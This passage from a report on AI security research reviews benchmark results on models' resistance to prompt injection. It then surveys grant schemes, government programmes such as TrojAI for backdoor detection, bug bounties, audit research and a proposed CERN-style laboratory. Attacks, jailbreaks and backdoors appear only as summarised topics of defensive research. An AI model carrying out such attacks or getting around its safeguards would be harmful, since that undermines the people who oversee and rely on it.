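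Models have also become more resistant to prompt injection. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, quotes results from a benchmark that gave attackers 15 attempts. They succeeded 2.0% of the time against Claude Opus 5 and 16.5% against Muse Spark, the most resistant model from any other company. They succeeded 20.0% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, hardly less than the 20.8% against its predecessor, GPT-5.5. Schneier, a security expert, concludes that nobody can prevent prompt injection in general but that companies are getting much better at blocking it in specific cases.

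The contests may have contributed to this progress, but the evidence doesn't show that they did. OpenAI and Anthropic were partners in the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, and both were due to receive the successful attacks on their own models, but only Anthropic's latest model improved much on this benchmark. When the organisers reran the collected attacks on Google's models, 45% worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on the newer Gemini 3 Pro. The paper doesn't name Google as a partner, so the contest's data probably contributed little to that improvement.

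Companies that received attacks could settle part of this question by rerunning them on their next models and publishing how many still worked. Attackers would learn almost nothing from that number. Each company would also have to state whether it had trained the model on those attacks. Gray Swan plans to repeat the contest with new scenarios and the latest models, and a company's results there would be better evidence of whether its fixes work against attacks it has not already seen.

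## How have large research programmes on model security been funded and proposed?

Governments, charities and AI companies pay outside researchers to study the safety of AI models, but only part of this money goes to model security. The rest funds work on alignment, society's ability to cope with AI failures, and military and scientific uses. Proposals for larger programmes include a government hackathon, bug bounties run by the Pentagon and an international laboratory modelled on CERN, the European particle physics centre.

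### Britain's grant schemes

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models and gives grants to outside researchers. Its largest grant scheme, the Alignment Project, began in July 2025 with just over £15 million and grew to £27 million as more governments, charities and companies joined. According to AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, the first round attracted more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. AISI assessed every application and shortlisted 101, and expert reviewers and a moderation board then examined the full proposals. Sixty projects, about one in thirteen applications, received grants averaging roughly £450,000.

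The AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* lists grants of £50,000 to £1 million. The programme can also offer researchers cloud computing, credits for using commercial models and regular advice from the institute's own alignment team. The credits are valuable because heavy testing is expensive, but they normally buy only the access that any paying customer has, with the safeguards on.

The institute describes three of the projects in detail. LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is building a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them, in ordinary language that people can inspect. Economists at Yale and MIT are studying how rules and incentives affect AI systems, and what such systems should remember or forget. A Stanford group is trying to make training outcomes more predictable. None of the three is mainly about deliberate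 attacks, but LawZero's system could help against prompt injection because it tracks where a piece of text came from and how much to trust it.

OpenAI gave £5.6 million, about a fifth of the fund's total. Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services also contributed. OpenAI says in Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund* that its gift doesn't influence which projects get funded. This is credible because the money went into a selection process that UK AISI already ran. But the institute depends on the same companies to let it test their models, which gives it a reason to avoid projects that might embarrass them.

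The programme's future is uncertain. When UK AISI announced the grants in February 2026, it promised that applications for a second round would open that summer. By August it had closed applications and thought it was unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, though it expected to offer other academic grants. It is too early to judge the results of the first round.

The Challenge Fund is smaller but closer to model security, because its topics include attempts to bypass safeguards. It opened in March 2025 with £5 million, according to Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research*. Universities and nonprofits in any country can apply for £50,000 to £200,000. According to the AI Security Institute's *Grants*, applicants hear within two to four weeks whether they are shortlisted, spend about two weeks improving the proposal with an institute staff member,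 and get a decision within four more weeks. The institute normally pays monthly in arrears, after researchers report on agreed milestones. This protects public money, but a small nonprofit without savings may struggle to pay its staff while it waits.

The UK AI Security Institute's first grant scheme, now closed to applicants, gave 20 projects up to £200,000 each. According to the institute's *Strengthening AI Resilience*, these projects study how to protect systems such as financial markets, healthcare and transport from AI failures. They may reduce the damage from a successful attack, but they are not designed to make models harder to attack.

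The British government launched the Laboratory for AI Security Research in November 2024. Sims reported in Security Matters that it started with £8.22 million in public money and invited companies to add more. Its partners include the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, the defence ministry's research laboratory, Oxford and Queen's University Belfast. The intelligence agencies can bring knowledge of real attackers that a university would not have, but they may also want to keep more of the results secret.

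The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports that the government promised UK AISI an additional £120 million in October 2026. *Budget Bytes* (2026), by the technology trade body techUK, reports more than £415 million for AI security in the same budget. Of this, £165 million goes to biosecurity, including a laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats, and £130 million goes to two cybersecurity projects. techUK does not say how much of UK AISI's share, if any, would go to grants for outside researchers.

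### American programmes

The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of American university research, gave Indiana University $1.18 million in September 2026 to look for flaws in the open models that scientists use. According to *Университет Индианы займётся поиском уязвимостей в открытых ИИ-моделях* (2026), the researchers will first identify the most popular models and map their weaknesses, then build tools that help scientists choose safer models and repair flaws, and finally test these tools on Jetstream2, a national computing service that supports hundreds of federal research projects. The team is concerned about hidden backdoors, prompt injection and leaks of patient data.

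The Indiana team doesn't need a company's permission, because anyone can download the models it studies. Its findings will be useful to scientists whatever happens to the leading commercial models, but they will provide only indirect evidence about those models. NSF has also funded more general work. In 2023 it joined the charity Open Philanthropy in offering up to $20 million for research on the safety of systems that learn from data.

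American defence and intelligence agencies have studied attacks on AI for longer. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, started a programme called GARD in 2019 to defend models against inputs designed to deceive them, and planned to finish it in 2024. DARPA's newer SABER programme is meant to build a red team for AI systems used on the battlefield. IARPA, which funds research for the intelligence agencies, started TrojAI in 2019 to find backdoors in models. Research teams submitted programs to detect backdoors, and the standards agency NIST tested them on models the teams had not seen. GARD and the early rounds of TrojAI dealt largely with image recognition, so their lasting contribution to language model security may be methods and testing tools more than particular defences.

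Congress set aside at least $55 million for NIST's work on AI in fiscal 2026, including up to $10 million for the testing centre now called CAISSI, according to Federal Budget IQ. NIST also runs programmes outside CAISSI. The newest, Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (AITE), started in July 2026 and tests models on data their developers have never seen, to prevent contamination.

PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* describes two voluntary ways to take part in the programme. Researchers can contribute a dataset, on which NIST will test leading models, and developers can submit a model for testing on everyone's datasets. The first tests cover quantum science, genomics and public safety videos, and NIST plans to add language tasks later. NIST warned that early scores would not predict how a model performs in general.

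AITE is therefore not yet a security programme, but a security version of its first route could help a university team. The team would write a test, and NIST would run it on models the team could not afford to query thousands of times. This would work better for measuring whether models refuse ordinary requests than for simulating determined attackers, who change their approach after each failure.

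NIST's earlier programme, ARIA (Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI), was broader. It combined tests of models with red teaming and trials by ordinary users to study what happens when people use a system. The programme needed developers to volunteer their systems, because NIST did not choose which ones to test. ARIA partly fulfilled an assignment in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and it is unclear whether the programme still runs.

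### Europe, Canada and private funders

The EU supported the European Lighthouse on Secure and Safe AI (ELSA), a network of universities, research institutes and companies led by the German security centre CISPA. It began in September 2022 with about €7.5 million for three years, which came to only about €100,000 a year for each of its more than 20 members. Networks like this mostly help researchers work together and share tests.

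Canada launched its AI Safety Institute in 2024 with a promise of C$50 million over five years. The institute does some of its research through CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation that supports projects proposed by academics, and some through the government's National Research Council. Both the institute and CIFAR also contribute to Britain's Alignment Project. This means researchers don't have to apply to each country separately, but it gives one British body more influence over which questions get attention.

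Private funding is roughly on the same scale. Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, funded about $12 million of technical alignment and oversight projects in 2024, according to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*. In 2023, the Frontier Model Forum announced an AI Safety Fund of more than $10 million, with money from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropists. A charity can move faster than a government and doesn't need to satisfy voters, but if one charity provides much of a field's money, researchers may avoid topics that its staff find unpromising.

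### How much money is this?

The table lists the public programmes above with known budgets. The dollar figures are approximate.

| Programme | Budget | In dollars | Main subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment Project | £27 million | $36 million | Alignment |
| Canada's AI Safety Institute | C$50 million over five years | $36 million | AI safety in general |
| NSF and Open Philanthropy, 2023 | Up to $20 million | $20 million | Safety of learning systems |
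| Laboratory for AI Security Research | £8.22 million to start | $11 million | Security |
| ELSA | €7.5 million over three years | $8.5 million | Safety and security |
| Challenge Fund | £5 million | $7 million | Safety and security |
| Systemic Safety Grants | Up to £4 million | $5 million | Society's resilience |
| NSF grant to Indiana University | $1.18 million | $1 million | Security of open models |

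The total is about $125 million, spread over several years. Microsoft, one of the companies behind the Alignment Project, said in January 2025 that it expected to spend about $80 billion on AI data centres in one financial year, which is more than $125 million every 14 hours.

This comparison exaggerates the imbalance in some ways. Data centres serve paying customers, and most of their cost has nothing to do with research. The total also omits the DARPA and IARPA programmes, the private funds, free computing from companies, the companies' own safety teams, and government testing institutes. UK AISI alone has about £66 million a year, according to Mint's *AI oversight*, so two years of its funding exceeds the table's total. A comparison with what companies spend on testing their own models would be fairer, but companies seldom publish that figure.

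In another way the comparison is too favourable, because only a minority of the $125 million is clearly for model security. Canada's contribution to the Alignment Project may also be counted twice in the total.

The short outside inquiry into the Hugging Face attack used about $400,000 of OpenAI credits. The largest Challenge Fund grant, £200,000, would cover about two thirds of that, with nothing left for salaries. A grant of this size can fund a careful study of a few models, but not an investigation that needs AI agents to read a company's logs.

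### Proposals for something larger

#### A hackathon and a bigger testing centre

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 proposed a hackathon in which American academics would test AI systems for security flaws, transparency, effectiveness and control over their use. The departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security would organise it with NSF, CAISI and universities. The plan would bring skilled people who don't want a government job into government testing. It included no budget, date or explanation of how the organisers would get the models, though CAISI could have used its existing agreements with companies.

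It is unclear whether the hackathon ever took place. CAISI did help with Gray Swan's contests, which attracted similar people, but AI companies helped pay for the prizes and Gray Swan controlled the platform. A government running its own hackathon could choose targets that no sponsor wanted to test. It would still need someone to follow up on the flaws participants found, which is more expensive than running the event.

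CAISI could do this work, and a bill in Congress, H.R. 9363, would write the centre into law and give it $20 million a year, twice what it received in each of the last three fiscal years. The House science committee approved the bill unanimously in June 2026. According to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*, the bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, believes the centre will need closer to $100 million. He proposed that amount in an amendment but withdrew it because nobody could yet know the right figure. Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, agreed that the centre could use more money and told the committee that people with the necessary skills can earn much more in private companies.

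More money would not solve all of the centre's problems. The Associated Press reported that the government hired a director in April 2026 and fired him within days, and that his replacement resigned after a few months. A testing programme takes longer to plan and staff than either director stayed. NIST (2026) also lists tracking competition with China and helping to spread American AI through the economy among the centre's main tasks, so even $100 million a year would not all go to model security.

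#### Government bug bounties

Congress ordered the Pentagon's AI office to develop a bug bounty for the general-purpose models it was adding to military systems, but the bounty covered only security flaws. *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, 2024), published by the Federation of American Scientists, proposed extending it to "unsafe model behaviors". A researcher could then claim a reward for showing that a model gives dangerous advice, even without breaking into a system.

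Under the plan, the Pentagon would run the bounty with public money, and its contracts would, where appropriate, require suppliers to allow participation. This is a practical way to get access, because a company that wants a contract has a reason to agree. Several companies had told Klyman and colleagues that they would not change their policies until the government forced them to.

The proposal has two significant limits. A bounty on military systems would not cover products the Pentagon doesn't use, and the draft law made the expansion "subject to the availability of appropriations", so the Pentagon would not have to act if Congress provided no money. It is unclear whether Congress took up the wording. In a related exercise, the Pentagon's AI office had more than 200 people test language models for use in military medicine and reported in January 2025 that they had found over 800 possible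 flaws. The exercise showed that the office could organise a large group of testers, but the number of findings is little indication of how serious they were.

Klyman and colleagues also wanted Congress to protect good-faith researchers from lawsuits and require AI platforms to share data with them. This would cost far less than a research programme. Without these changes, a government could pay for a study that a company's terms of service forbid.

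#### Research to make audits possible

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage and colleagues ask charities, governments and frontier developers to fund an "Auditability R&D and Pilots" portfolio to make the paper's two highest levels of assurance feasible and affordable. The leading companies would test the new methods with auditors, starting with AAL-3.

The trials are the most useful part of the proposal. Researchers can develop cryptographic proofs and sealed chips at a university, but they can't test there how the tools perform on thousands of processors at a company training several models at once. A company would take part only if it trusted the tools not to leak its secrets, and it could withdraw if they revealed something embarrassing.

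Evaluators now embedded at OpenAI and Anthropic have some of the access already, ahead of the research, but OpenAI's first assignments are much narrower than an AAL-3 audit would be.

In September 2026, the Federation of American Scientists proposed an independent clearinghouse that would accredit evaluators, help fund them and assign auditors to audits. It resembles the pooled fund for evaluators discussed earlier, and would do more to make auditors independent than to improve their tools.

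#### A CERN for AI safety

Twelve European countries founded CERN in 1954 to build physics experiments that none could afford alone, and they shared the cost according to national income. Several people have since proposed a similar laboratory for AI. In 2023, Lewis Ho of Google DeepMind and colleagues suggested an international "AI Safety Project", modelled on CERN and the fusion experiment ITER, that would give safety researchers large amounts of computing power, engineering support and access to advanced models.

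Governments would presumably pay most of the cost, perhaps with contributions from companies. The laboratory could work on problems that are too expensive for universities and not profitable enough for companies. A permanent staff could also preserve methods and test data when individual grants end.

CERN owns its particle accelerators, but the most capable models belong to private companies. The laboratory could ask companies to lend their models, as Ho and colleagues envisaged, but it would then depend on their cooperation. It could instead train its own, but even the more than a billion Swiss francs that CERN's members pay each year, many times the total in the table, equals only about a week of Microsoft's planned spending on data centres. Training a model would also create another powerful system that thieves could steal.

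An international AI laboratory could do harm by hiring the best safety researchers away from companies, where they can influence a model before its release. It would also be harder to run openly than CERN, where physicists can publish nearly everything, because the laboratory's member governments would have to agree on who could see a jailbreak that still worked.

Nobody has built a shared laboratory like CERN for this research. In February 2025, the European Commission compared its plan to raise €20 billion for very large AI computing centres to CERN, but those centres are meant for training models. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science has no shared laboratory either. It lets government institutes compare methods, which is cheaper and easier to agree on than building a laboratory.

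### Grants, a laboratory, prizes or shared access?

Each form of funding suits some questions better than others.

| Form | Speed | Independence | Secrecy | Access to the newest models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grants | Months before work begins | Researchers control the work, but funders choose the topics | Usually open, so poorly suited to dangerous material | Mostly what customers can buy |
| Central laboratory | Fast once it has staff, slow to set up | Protected from companies, exposed to politics | Best suited to dangerous or classified work | Good, if companies agree |
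| Prizes | Weeks | Sponsors choose the targets | Weak, unless entrants are vetted | Possible, often on test copies |
| Shared computing and model access | Fast once researchers have approval | Depends on who approves them | Depends on vetting and monitoring | Whatever companies allow |

The Alignment Project took about seven months from its launch to its first awards. This delay doesn't matter much for a mathematician studying why training produces unpredictable results, but a researcher who wants to test a particular model may find that the company has replaced it before the money arrives. The Challenge Fund's decisions take eight to ten weeks, which is much better, although hiring somebody to do the work can easily take longer.

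Prizes are faster than grants and can cost much less. The 2025 contest by UK AISI and Gray Swan paid out less than a third of the average Alignment Project grant, which is about $600,000, though this comparison leaves out the organisers' costs and the time of entrants who won nothing. A contest can reveal thousands of ways to make a model fail, but unlike a grant, it gives entrants little reason to spend a year working out what those failures have in common.

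A central laboratory is the safest place for the most dangerous questions, such as whether an unprotected model could help someone make a biological weapon. Few universities could store these questions securely, and no open contest should include them. But another country's government can try to cut off a government laboratory's access to new models, as when the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold theirs from UK AISI in September 2026. An international laboratory would face the same risk as long as most of the leading developers were American.

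Shared access could help the other three forms, because money alone does not let researchers test an unreleased model or switch off its safeguards. NSF's National AI Research Resource pilot already passes on computing credits from companies to researchers. In Britain, OpenAI and Anthropic have promised up to £200 million in credits and access for the new biosecurity programme, according to techUK. That is more than seven times the size of the whole Alignment Project, but it probably overstates the cost to the companies, which set the price of their own credits. Companies can also withdraw donated access, so a funder would be wise to get written terms that last as long as the research.

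UK AISI is well placed to combine these forms because it gives grants, helps run contests and tests some models before release, with access to information about their safeguards. It can't simply pass this access on to everyone who wins a grant, because the companies gave it to the institute. It could ask companies to let a few vetted researchers work on its premises, where staff could supervise the sensitive tests. These researchers would keep the right to publish their general findings. A student in another country could still work on a model with downloadable weights.

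Companies could also keep old versions of their models available to grant holders, because a two-year project is likely to outlast the model it began with. Running an outdated model for a few dozen research teams would cost money, but it would not disclose trade secrets or put current products at risk.
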